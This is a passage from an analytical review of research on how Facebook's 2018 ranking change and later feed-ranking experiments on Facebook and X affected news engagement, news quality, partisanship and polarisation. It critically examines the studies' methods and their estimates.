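| Chiou and Tucker | Visits arriving from Facebook or Twitter | 136 news sites | October 2017 to March 2018 |
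| Reuning and colleagues | Reactions, comments and shares on party pages | Over 1,000 local US parties | January 2016 to August 2021 |
| *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm* | Reactions to outlets' own posts | 40 US news outlets | January 2016 to February 2025 |

### More sharing without more traffic

Engagement with news links fell through 2017, rose from early 2018 to early 2020 and then dropped abruptly. Fraxanet and colleagues found these turning points by fitting connected straight lines to the monthly series for each type of engagement and letting the data determine where the lines bent. Most series bent twice, once around the 2018 release and once around early 2020, when Facebook reduced the weight on reshares. Because the lines are connected, this method can detect changes in slope but can't show whether engagement also jumped.

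Links to other websites followed much the same path, but rose more suddenly after 2018. A change to the whole feed would explain that, while a surge of interest in politics would not.

Publishers had expected to lose readers because of the release, and some said that they did. The digital publisher LittleThings closed in 2018 and blamed the change. Shaw cites 2018 research by Gruen that found engagement fell for smaller and non-profit news organisations.

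Chiou and Tucker tested for a general loss of visits from Facebook using a difference-in-differences comparison with Twitter, which did not change its ranking in those months. After the release, visits from Facebook fell by about 4% relative to Twitter, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%, so a substantial loss remains possible. The data cover only two months after the release.

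They found more evidence that a less famous change had an effect. In December 2017 Facebook began demoting engagement bait, and visits then fell by about 14% relative to Twitter. (The paper also gives 24%, but its coefficient implies 14%.) The newest quarter of sites lost about 37%, while older sites were largely unaffected. Sites that were good at attracting visitors from search engines seem to have recovered by January, perhaps because they found other ways to rank well.

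The 14% figure is shaky, however. As a check, Chiou and Tucker ran a similar comparison for November 2017, when they knew of no change, and found a fall of about 20%. That fall wasn't statistically significant, but it was larger than the effect they were trying to measure, so visits from the two platforms may already have been diverging.

Reactions to outlets' own posts fell, while shares of their links rose. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm* dates the break in reactions to 19 March 2018, with a likely range from 5 February to 22 April. The average post drew about 1,960 reactions in the year before the break and 1,550 in the two years after it, a fall of 21% that was not statistically significant.

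These results are compatible, because Facebook had cut the space for posts from publishers' pages and given more to posts from friends. An article could therefore get fewer reactions on a newspaper's own page but more shares from readers, and bring the newspaper about as many visits as before. The falls in traffic at BuzzFeed and Topix could also be real even if the typical site lost nothing, because an average can include large gains and losses.

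### Which outlets gained and which lost

Shaw found that whether an outlet gained or lost engagement depended on how reliable the public thought it was, as measured by a 2017 survey of Americans. From the year before the release to the year after, engagement rose by about 23% for outlets that scored below roughly the level of *USA Today* and fell by about 20% for those above it. Shaw found a similar pattern using expert ratings.

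The "unreliable" group therefore includes a good deal of ordinary news, for example from Yahoo, whose engagement more than doubled. The finding compares how well-known outlets fared and doesn't measure how much false news people shared.

Before the release, engagement with the two groups was declining slightly and in parallel. Afterwards the less reliable group climbed steeply, while the more reliable group fell and then levelled off. Shaw interprets the gradual divergence as users slowly adjusting to the new feed. The graph uses three-month moving averages, though, which would make even a sudden jump look gradual. Monthly figures for the start of 2018 do suggest a climb:

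| Share of all news shares on Facebook | January 2018 | February 2018 | March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable outlets in the sample | 7.7% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| More reliable outlets in the sample | 4.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| All other outlets | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% |

By these figures, the 35 outlets in the study received only about an eighth of all news shares, so the study leaves out most news sharing.

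Visits to the outlets' websites and Google searches for their names did not diverge in the same way, so the less reliable outlets had not simply become more popular. The outlets' political leaning did not predict which ones gained. Shaw also found the shift among left-leaning, moderate and right-leaning users, although it partly reversed among right-leaning users after three months.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is Facebook's "trusted sources" update, made at the same time, which demoted outlets that people widely distrusted in surveys. But this should have helped the more reliable outlets, and they lost ground. Demoting engagement bait should have had a similar effect. Neither change can directly explain Shaw's result, though some readers may have moved from demoted fringe sites to the less reliable outlets in the sample. Shaw argues against this because the share of all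 other outlets stayed level. That makes such a move less likely but doesn't rule it out, because in such a large group a rise at some outlets could have offset a fall at fringe sites.

The trusted-sources update seems to have hurt a few outlets. In an earlier draft, Shaw estimated that the three least trusted outlets, which scored about the same as Breitbart and Infowars, got about half the engagement that the general pattern predicted. But in the newer draft, Shaw assumes that the update did not directly affect the outlets in the sample.

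Fraxanet and colleagues saw something similar in their larger set of websites, using quality scores that combine six expert ratings. Low-quality sites usually received 20% to 30% of news clicks. This share dropped suddenly around March 2018, when a set of sites with very low scores began to receive almost no clicks. It then rose again, mainly because of conservative users.

The trusted-sources update is a plausible cause of that drop, because a demotion aimed at distrusted sites might make one set of sites vanish, which a higher weight on comments would not normally do. But Fraxanet and colleagues did not test this, and their data can't separate the effects of the two changes.

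The studies found that the quality of news worsened after the 2018 release, though they define quality differently. They seem to differ on how long the change lasted. The gap Shaw found between the two groups persisted throughout the year of data. In the longer series, low-quality news became more common at first and then gradually declined until early 2020, which looks more like a temporary rise than a step. Shaw's data end too early to show such a reversal, and the mainstream outlets may have behaved differently from the rest.

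The two studies are also not independent of each other, because any fault in Meta's data affects both. The data had at least one serious fault. Until September 2021, it left out US users whose politics Facebook had not classified, who account for more than half of engagement. Meta reportedly corrected the omission later.

### Did sharing become more partisan?

Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts that greater homophily will help unreliable and divisive articles. To test this, Shaw first needed to measure homophily from data that contain no individual users. The dataset does sort users into five groups, from very left-wing to very right-wing. Shaw estimated how many extra views an article got in group j next month for each share in group i this month:

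views in j next month = β × views in j this month + (θ − χ × distance between i and j) × shares in i this month

Including this month's views helps separate the effect of a share from the article's general appeal. χ (chi) measures homophily. Suppose one extra share among strong conservatives brings 10 more views among other strong conservatives but only 2 among strong liberals, who are four groups away. Extra views fall by 2 with each group, so χ is 2.

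Homophily rose over about three months after January 2018, and every monthly figure after the release was higher than every figure before it. Shaw describes the increase as 117%, but that figure is a change of 1.17 in the natural logarithm, so homophily rose to about 3.2 times its earlier level (e^1.17).

Part of this may reflect all shares becoming more effective, rather than homophily in the usual sense. If the release doubled the extra views from every share, the 10 and 2 extra views in the example would become 20 and 4. χ would double even though conservatives' shares still produced five times as many extra views among other conservatives as among liberals. This is plausible because the release was designed to give friends' posts more space.

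Shaw then used the release as an instrument, an outside event that changes homophily and affects the outcomes only through homophily. With one release date, the calculation amounts to a division:

effect of homophily = change in log outcome / change in log homophily

The result is an elasticity, the percentage change in an outcome for each 1% rise in homophily. Multiplying it by 1.17 recovers the size of the change at the release:

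| Outcome | Elasticity, nine months either side | Elasticity, three months either side | Implied change at the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of unreliable over reliable outlets | 0.39 | 0.34 | +57% |
| Average divisiveness of shared articles | 0.05 | 0.04 (not significant) | +6% |
| Partisan sharing | 0.44 | 0.52 | +67% |

The earlier draft gave 0.41, 0.05 and 0.46. The nine-month estimates use 18 monthly observations and the three-month estimates use only six, so it is easy to overestimate their precision.

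The assumption that the release worked only through homophily is doubtful. Facebook also changed the rewards for comments and reshares and cut the reach of publishers' pages, and any of these could have changed which articles people shared. The last column is more credible than the elasticities because it assumes only that the release as a whole caused the changes.

"Partisan sharing" here means how much more likely people are to share an article they have seen if it comes from their own side than if it comes from the other side. It rose clearly at the release and stayed higher. But the news in people's feeds did not become more partisan, probably because they saw fewer posts from the publishers they had chosen to follow. Shaw therefore attributes the rise to a change in behaviour, the "agitation bubble".

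A simpler explanation doesn't involve a change in behaviour. A formula that rewards predicted reshares will pick out the articles each person is most likely to share. Conservatives might see the same number of conservative articles as before, but a more shareable selection of them. Shares per view would then rise even if everyone's habits stayed the same. Shares per view did rise for nearly all outlets, which is consistent with both this explanation and Shaw's.

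The evidence on divisiveness is the weakest. A language model rated a sample of headlines for divisiveness from 1 to 10, and a second model, trained on those ratings to score the rest, was particularly inaccurate for the most and least divisive headlines. Before the release, each extra point of divisiveness went with about 860 more shares. Afterward, that difference grew by about 250 shares for an outlet near the reliability cutoff, and by more for less reliable outlets. Most of the advantage of divisive headlines therefore predated the release.

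Fraxanet and colleagues measured partisanship by comparing the average political leaning of the sites that conservatives and liberals clicked on. This ideological gap was narrowing in 2017, widened moderately around the release, and narrowed again until early 2020. Both studies point to more partisan engagement in 2018, but the longer series doesn't show a lasting increase.

### The local parties' later break

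The rise in engagement with local Republican pages on Facebook in autumn 2018 came months after the announcement. Reuning and colleagues dated it with a model that finds the most likely point of change. An interview with two of the researchers, Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the number of times people shared the parties' posts:

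| | January to June 2018 | January to June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Democratic parties | 222,297 | 800,659 |
| Local Republican parties | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |

The first column covers the six months in which Facebook introduced the new formula, and Democrats were still ahead by almost half. If the January release caused the Republican lead, the effect took a long time to appear. Supporters and party volunteers might have needed that long to learn what worked. Facebook also adjusted the formula during 2018, and one of those adjustments may have mattered more than the original release.

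Meta told NBC News that the researchers' explanation was "implausible", according to Engadget. Meta said that the new formula had reduced public content, including posts from political parties, and that the trend seemed to coincide with a divisive election cycle.

The first objection is weak, because even the Democrats' shares more than tripled. The second is stronger, since the break came close to the midterm elections of November 2018. But there was no national election in the first half of 2019, when the Republicans' lead was two to one. The lack of a matching rise on Twitter also makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm less likely, though there could still have been a surge among the kind of people who follow a county party on Facebook, because the two platforms have different users.

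Shaw's results provide little support for the ranking explanation. If the formula had favoured the right in general, right-leaning outlets should have gained significantly more than left-leaning ones, but they did not. The formula could still have favoured something that local Republican parties did more of, such as posting material that drew long arguments, but testing that would require examining the posts themselves.

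### The second break and Covid-19

Engagement reversed direction in early 2020, but quality fell and the ideological gap widened again. Fraxanet and colleagues found that the share of clicks to low-quality sites dropped sharply around March, this time across all such sites. It then rebounded to about 30%, mainly because of a group of sites with somewhat higher scores than those that had disappeared in 2018. Conservative users again drove most of the rebound. They moved towards far-right sites, and the gap between their clicks and liberals' grew much more than it had in 2018.

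This does not fit easily with a simple account in which rewarding engagement makes news worse and reducing the reward makes it better. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that the cut to reshares may have backfired by making comments relatively more important. In their data, people at both political extremes comment much more per view than moderates, while sharing is spread more evenly. A formula that relies less on reshares and more on comments could therefore give people at the extremes more influence.

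The idea follows the same reasoning as the popularity model of Germano, who worked on both studies. This hypothesis fits the pattern, but the data contain no ranking weights with which to check it.

Covid-19 is at least as good an explanation as the ranking change. The pandemic began to spread widely in the United States in March 2020, bringing new demand for health news, many false claims and a political fight over lockdowns. The 2020 election campaign was also under way. Fraxanet and colleagues couldn't find an exact date for the ranking change and chose March as the most likely month, with February and April also possible. Monthly data can't separate the effects of two events that close together, particularly when the date of one is uncertain.

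Reactions to outlets' own posts rose by more than half from April 2020 to March 2021, to about 2,400 per post, while engagement with news links was falling. People may have turned to news pages during the pandemic and the election while the cut to reshares kept links from spreading as far. That would fit both trends, but neither study tests it.

### Less news from 2021, and more in 2025

The clearest change in the visibility of news began in February 2021, when Facebook began testing a reduction in political content. It applied the change worldwide in July 2022 and went further in April 2023. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm* reports that reactions to outlets' posts fell by about 78%, from roughly 2,400 per post to 520.

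The fall began from an unusually high level because of the pandemic and the election. It was about two-thirds when measured from the calmer period between March 2018 and April 2020, which is still about three times the size of the 2018 fall in the same series.

Reactions per post declined over more than two years, but did not drop significantly when the first tests began. The two significant drops came around April 2022, from about 1,790 to 1,190, and around June 2023, from 850 to 520. Low-quality outlets had drawn more reactions than high-quality ones during earlier elections, but they lost the most, and by 2023 there was little difference between the two groups.

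The evidence that ranking caused this decline is stronger than it is for any of the 2018 findings. Facebook had said it would show less of this content. Outlets kept posting, visits to a subset of their websites stayed fairly stable, and news sharing did not fall on other platforms. Reactions to posts from 21 large non-news pages rose by 78% over the same period, so people had not stopped using Facebook.

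The non-news pages are a flawed comparison group, though. Removing news from a feed leaves room for posts from shops, sports leagues and film companies, so the same change probably helped those pages. If so, the difference between the two groups overstates the loss to news. The fall in reactions to news doesn't depend on that comparison.

Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would stop demoting political content. Average reactions to news posts rose from about 630 to 1,190, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The estimated date of this increase is 9 December 2024, four weeks before the announcement, with a likely range from 11 November to 12 January. Meta may have changed the ranking before announcing it, or the election and the change of government may have revived interest in news. The data end on 13 February 2025, less than four weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration,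 which is too soon to tell whether lower-quality outlets kept their advantage.

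## Did people become more polarised or less happy?

Researchers know much less about how the 2018 release affected people than about how it affected posts. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who were probably exposed to the new ranking became more likely to place themselves away from the political centre, though an election may explain part of the Italian result. Facebook found no effect on general well-being in its own survey, but that survey could not detect changes that reached all its users at once.

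### Italians who follow politics online

Germano and colleagues, whose popularity model predicts that rewarding shares will increase polarisation, made a difference-in-differences comparison using weekly or monthly Ipsos polls of representative samples of Italian voters. Among people who named the internet as a main source for their political opinions, they compared those interviewed from June to December 2017 with those interviewed from January to June 2018, then subtracted the change over the same period among everyone else.

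The survey has no questions about Facebook. Germano and colleagues use the internet as a stand-in for it because Facebook had 34 million monthly users in Italy, about 60% of the population and far more than Instagram or Twitter.

Their measure of extremism counts anyone who chose "left", "right" or either extreme rather than the centre, centre-left or centre-right, a broad group that included 36% of people before the release. They calculated affective polarisation from how likely people said they were to vote for each party, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is zero for someone who gives every party the same number and high for someone who gives one party 10 and the rest 0.

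| Outcome in Italy | Average before the release | Effect, January to June 2018 | Effect, April to December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moderate ideology | 36% | +4.6 points (1.7) | +5.0 points (2.1) |
| Affective polarisation | 1.21 | +0.067 (0.030) | +0.080 (0.040) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and all four effects are statistically significant. For the first half of 2018, they come to about 0.10 standard deviations for ideology and 0.12 for affective polarisation. (The paper's text puts the second at 0.9, but its own table implies 0.12.)

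The two groups followed similar ideological paths in 2017, and the difference between them became significant only from the third month after the January release. This delay would be expected if publishers and users changed their habits slowly in response to the new ranking. But Italy also held a general election on 4 March 2018, which could also explain the timing.

### Could the election explain it?

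If the election had polarised all Italians equally, the subtraction would have removed its effect. Germano and colleagues also compared people interviewed in the same region at the same time, and allowed the effects of characteristics such as age, education and religiosity to change after the release. The election could still bias the estimate if it affected people who follow politics online differently from other people of the same age and education.

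To address this, they dropped January to March 2018 and compared the second half of 2017 with April to December 2018. The effects became slightly larger, as the last column of the table shows, so a brief burst of campaign excitement is an unlikely explanation. But the election result could have had lasting effects. The Five Star Movement, which grew out of a blog and organised largely online, won more votes than any other party and formed a government with the right-wing League in June. That could have changed how people who follow politics online saw themselves, even without Facebook's change.

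An election is especially likely to distort the measure of affective polarisation, because the measure uses voting intentions. A person who settles on one party scores higher even if they don't dislike the others any more than before. In the simplest version of the analysis, the score rose by 0.126 among people who didn't rely on the internet for politics, and by only 0.049 more than that among people who did. Ipsos also left out the necessary questions in February and March 2018, so nobody can check whether the score rose before or after the vote.

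Another problem is that the analysis compares groups of respondents, not the same people before and after. If the campaign led committed partisans to start following politics online, the online group would have become more extreme without anyone changing their views.

The size of the ideology effect is also a reason for caution. Many people in the comparison group must have used Facebook too. Suppose that 90% of the online group and 50% of the comparison group did, and that the release affected people only through their own use. To produce a gap of 4.6 points, the release would have had to make each user about 11.5 points more likely to leave the centre within six months (4.6 / 0.4). The true figure could be lower if Facebook mainly affects people who use it for politics, but this would still be a very large effect for a change in ranking.

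### Facebook users in the United States

The American data avoid two of these problems, because the Pew Research Center asked people which social media they used and the United States had no national election in the first half of 2018. Germano and colleagues compared Facebook users with users of other social media in three Pew surveys before the release (January 2016, July 2016 and August 2017) and three after it (May 2018, July 2018 and July 2019). Here "non-moderate" means "very liberal" or "very conservative", which described 19% of people before the release.

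After the release, Facebook users became 7.2 points more likely to describe themselves in this way relative to the comparison group (standard error 3.4), a rise of nearly 0.2 standard deviations. Before the release, they had been about 5 points less likely to do so than similar people in the comparison group, so most of the estimated rise closed an existing gap.

When Germano and colleagues used only the surveys from August 2017 to July 2018, the estimate remained stable at 7.8 points, but its standard error grew to 4.8. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 17, so this narrower comparison is consistent with no effect. With only three earlier surveys, it is also hard to tell whether the two groups were already following different trends, although the researchers found no significant sign of this.

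The make-up of the two groups may have changed as well. The Cambridge Analytica data scandal broke in March 2018, and some people left Facebook because of it. If they were more moderate than the people who stayed, the remaining users would look more extreme.

The American results make it less likely that the Italian election explains all of the findings. However, the Pew surveys did not measure affective polarisation, so the only evidence that the release made people more hostile to their opponents comes from Italy.

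### Facebook's survey of 100,000 people

In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users on the new ranking with a group kept off it for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite an internal document, general well-being did not differ between the groups.

Users' opinions of Facebook itself hardly changed either. In a 2018 holdout test, the new ranking increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5% (from 20% of users to 20.1%, for example). A 2019 document reported barely significant or non-significant effects on satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who were important to the user.

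This could still be consistent with the surveys from the summer of 2018 in which many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Those users were judging a change over time, whereas the holdout tests compared two groups at the same time. A decline in the posts available to everyone would have affected both groups, so the tests would not have detected it.

Suppose the new ranking changes a person's well-being by *a* through the posts it selects for that person's feed, and by *b* through changes in how friends and pages behave. People on the new ranking experience both effects, and people in the holdout still experience something close to *b*. The comparison gives

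(a + b) − b = a

If *a* were −0.01 standard deviations and *b* were −0.05, the release would have lowered well-being by 0.06, but the survey would only be testing for an effect of 0.01.

The same problem could hide a benefit. Facebook hoped that people would feel better if their friends commented on their posts more often. Whether friends see a post depends on the ranking of the friends' feeds, not the author's, so people in the holdout could also receive the extra comments. The survey would then understate any improvement.

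In *What Can We Learn From the First Studies*, Iyer and a colleague raise a similar objection to later experiments on individual users. Iyer spent more than four years working on Facebook's effects on society.

An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. If the ranking lowered well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for a tenth of users and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations.

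### How small an effect can a survey detect?

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which few ranking changes reach on broad measures such as well-being, would take an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Detecting one that small takes a large sample. With two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result:

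n ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations.

| True effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Researchers need fewer people if they also survey everyone beforehand, because a person's earlier answers predict much of the later ones.

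By the same reasoning, Facebook's survey could probably have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations if half of the 100,000 people were in the holdout, or 0.03 if only a tenth were. The lack of a difference therefore makes it unlikely that a person's own feed (*a*) had even a modest average effect on well-being over six months.

Well-being and polarisation can change independently, so Facebook's result doesn't contradict the findings from Italy and the United States. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) found in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that rankings designed to be less divisive lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on well-being. Narrower outcomes are often easier to change than either well-being or polarisation. When Instagram hid like counts, people reported 2% less negative social comparison, but their general well-being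 did not change.

These small effects also help explain why companies rely on proxies such as comments and visits. A 2020 internal Facebook document described measures of users' sentiment towards the company as often "too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

The Italian estimate for affective polarisation, 0.12 standard deviations, is more than twice the usual upper limit for a ranking change. It may be larger because it includes the effects of friends, publishers and politicians, which experiments on individual users leave out. It may also include some of the effect of the election. The survey data can't show how much each contributed.

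### Did the divisions long predate Facebook?

Facebook replied to the 2021 leak that some partisan divisions were decades older than the company. This is well supported for the United States. Stray and colleagues report that the gap between how warmly Americans feel towards their own party and the other one grew by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, on a 100-point scale.

Cunningham, who worked at Facebook as an economist and data scientist, gives more reasons to doubt that social media caused most of the rise in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* He points out that polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media appeared, and that much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also carry a lot of partisan argument. He says other countries have not had a similar increase, although Stray and colleagues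 say some have seen long-term rises in polarisation.

The evidence about people without internet access is weaker than it looks. If politicians and broadcasters become harsher because harsh content does well on Facebook, people who have never used the site will still hear them. Comparing people with and without internet access would miss this effect, as a holdout does.

Cunningham also warns against concluding too much from small experimental effects. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, while changing users' Facebook feeds for about six weeks changed their polarisation by less than 0.03. He roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because they are short, change only part of the feed and don't change the feeds of users' friends and family. An experimental effect of 0.03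 would imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, about a quarter to just over half of the 40-year growth. The multiplier is a judgement, and it concerns years of social media use, so it can't be applied to the first six months of one release.

None of this rules out the narrower claim that the 2018 release made hostility worse, because hostility could have been rising since the 1980s and still have risen faster after January 2018.

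In national surveys, such a change would be hard to distinguish from chance, even if the earlier trend were known exactly. Growth of 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years is a little under 0.03 a year, so a release that raised polarisation by 0.03 would have added about a year's growth. The difference between two surveys of 3,000 people each, one before the release and one after, would have a standard error of about 0.026, which is nearly as large as that rise.

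## What happens when ranking is changed for some users and not others?

Randomised experiments can detect smaller effects than national surveys, because users with and without the change live through the same elections and news. When researchers removed Facebook's ranking for some users for three months in 2020, those users saw different posts, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Later experiments on X shifted attitudes slightly, and which attitudes shifted depended on what the researchers changed.

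### Chronological feeds and fewer reshares in 2020

Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to run experiments with outside academics. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023) reports that Meta could not restrict or censor the findings and that the academic lead authors had the final say on the research. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the team recruited people by placing invitations at the top of their feeds.

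Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from 24 September to 23 December. They gave a random group a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the others on the usual ranking. The chronological feed has no ranking objective, so the study compared ranking with no ranking rather than one objective with another.

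People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and sources. The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce both disagreement on issues and affective polarisation, but neither changed detectably. One possible reason is that the changes in content offset each other, since more untrustworthy content might make people more hostile and less uncivil content might make them less so.

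Another experiment in the series is more relevant to the 2018 formula, which gave reshares a high weight. For three months, the researchers removed most reshared posts from some users' feeds. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that these users saw much less political news, clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news at the end, but that their polarisation and political attitudes did not change significantly. Reshares therefore seem to have carried useful news as well as the misinformation that worried Facebook's staff. A third experiment, which Stray and colleagues cite, demoted posts from like-minded sources and also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

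### The emergency ranking of November 2020

Facebook's usual ranking changed while the chronological experiment ran. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures altered the control group's feeds and that the original article had not reported them.

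Bagchi and colleagues used Meta's data on shared links to estimate how much the ordinary feed had changed. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that gap.

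A rough calculation suggests how much the measures could have widened the gap. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59, a gap of 41%. The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% on those days and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have averaged about 68 without them, a gap of 32%. Even if the measures had applied on all 91 days, removing their effect would leave a gap of 22%.

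By this calculation, the emergency ranking made the difference larger, but there would have been a difference without it. The calculation is rough because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them. A surge in election falsehoods could also have hidden part of the emergency measures' effect, in which case 24% is too low.

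Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their article that giving the treatment group a different alternative to the usual ranking might have produced different results. The objection, however, is about the control group, whose ranking changed partway through the study. Fraxanet and colleagues refer readers to the letters published with the article, in which the two sides continued the argument, and cite the episode as a case where undisclosed changes could affect the conclusions of a well-designed study.

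The criticism also limits what can be concluded from the finding on attitudes. Random assignment still makes the experiment a fair test of the ranking in force at the time. But if Facebook's ordinary ranking makes people more hostile, an unusually cautious version might not, so the experiment could have missed the effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a similar comparison in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and 76% of the participants were already using the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched ranking on and others switched it off, which let the researchers test the effects of both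 changes. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

| Outcome (standard deviations) | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
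| Partisanship and affective polarisation, combined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching ranking on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. If switching it off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, a gap as large as the one in the researchers' overall index of opinions would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, judging from the published estimates and P values.

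Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. X's ranking showed users fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and those follows remain in place when ranking is switched off. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had used the chronological feed throughout. People who switched ranking off kept following the accounts they had added while it was on. Something similar could explain why the 2020 experiment on Facebook found no effect on attitudes, since its participants' feeds also reflected years of earlier choices.

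The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, which weakens the comparison. The people who switched ranking on came from the minority who had avoided it (about 1,200 of the 4,965). They were older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results. But people who deliberately choose a chronological feed might also react differently to a ranked one in ways that a survey doesn't record.

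### What people engage with and what they say they want

Neither comparison separates the effect of rewarding engagement from the effect of ranking itself. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by comparing Twitter's engagement ranking with a ranking based on what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets from each of 806 people's ranked timelines and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which timeline each came from.

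The tweets from the ranked timeline were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Their authors seemed angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

Overall, people valued the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the site for longer. For political tweets, ranking seems to have improved the proxy, time on the site, while worsening the target, how much people valued what they saw.

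Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's engagement timeline, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines, and the two did not differ significantly in their effect on people's feelings about their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and did not narrow people's reading to their own side. So asking people what they want does not by itself produce a less divisive feed. This was a hard test, though, because there were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of them had already been picked for engagement.

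Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without assigning anyone to a different feed, in the observational study *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026). They asked 715 American X users in autumn 2024 to rank their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts those people followed. They then tested which posts X's ranking favoured.

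A correlation of 1 would mean that people's values and the values in the posts came in the same order, and −1 that the order was reversed. The correlation was 0.30 for all posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the posts the ranking favoured. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. Because X's formula weighted replies so heavily, arguing with a post could bring the user more posts like it. But the evidence about replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 acts of engagement from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, as in engagement overall, the pattern rests on about 65 replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

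### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a change to a single feature of the feed. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder the posts in their feeds as the page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and marked the post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

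After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds of the treatment groups for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the person's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers note that American partisans had taken about three years to drift that far apart. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

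The average participant viewed 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile before the experiment. A 91% cut removed about 15 of these, while a 23% increase added about 4, yet feelings moved by a similar amount. Perhaps a few extra attacks on the other side are enough to matter, or perhaps the true effects differ and the samples were too small to show the difference.

In surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness changed by about four to five points on a 100-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by the post-experiment survey. The preprint reported no significant effect on how much people used X. The version published in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, still reported the shift of about two degrees. But according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people whose feeds showed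 less partisan animosity did spend less time on X and give fewer likes.

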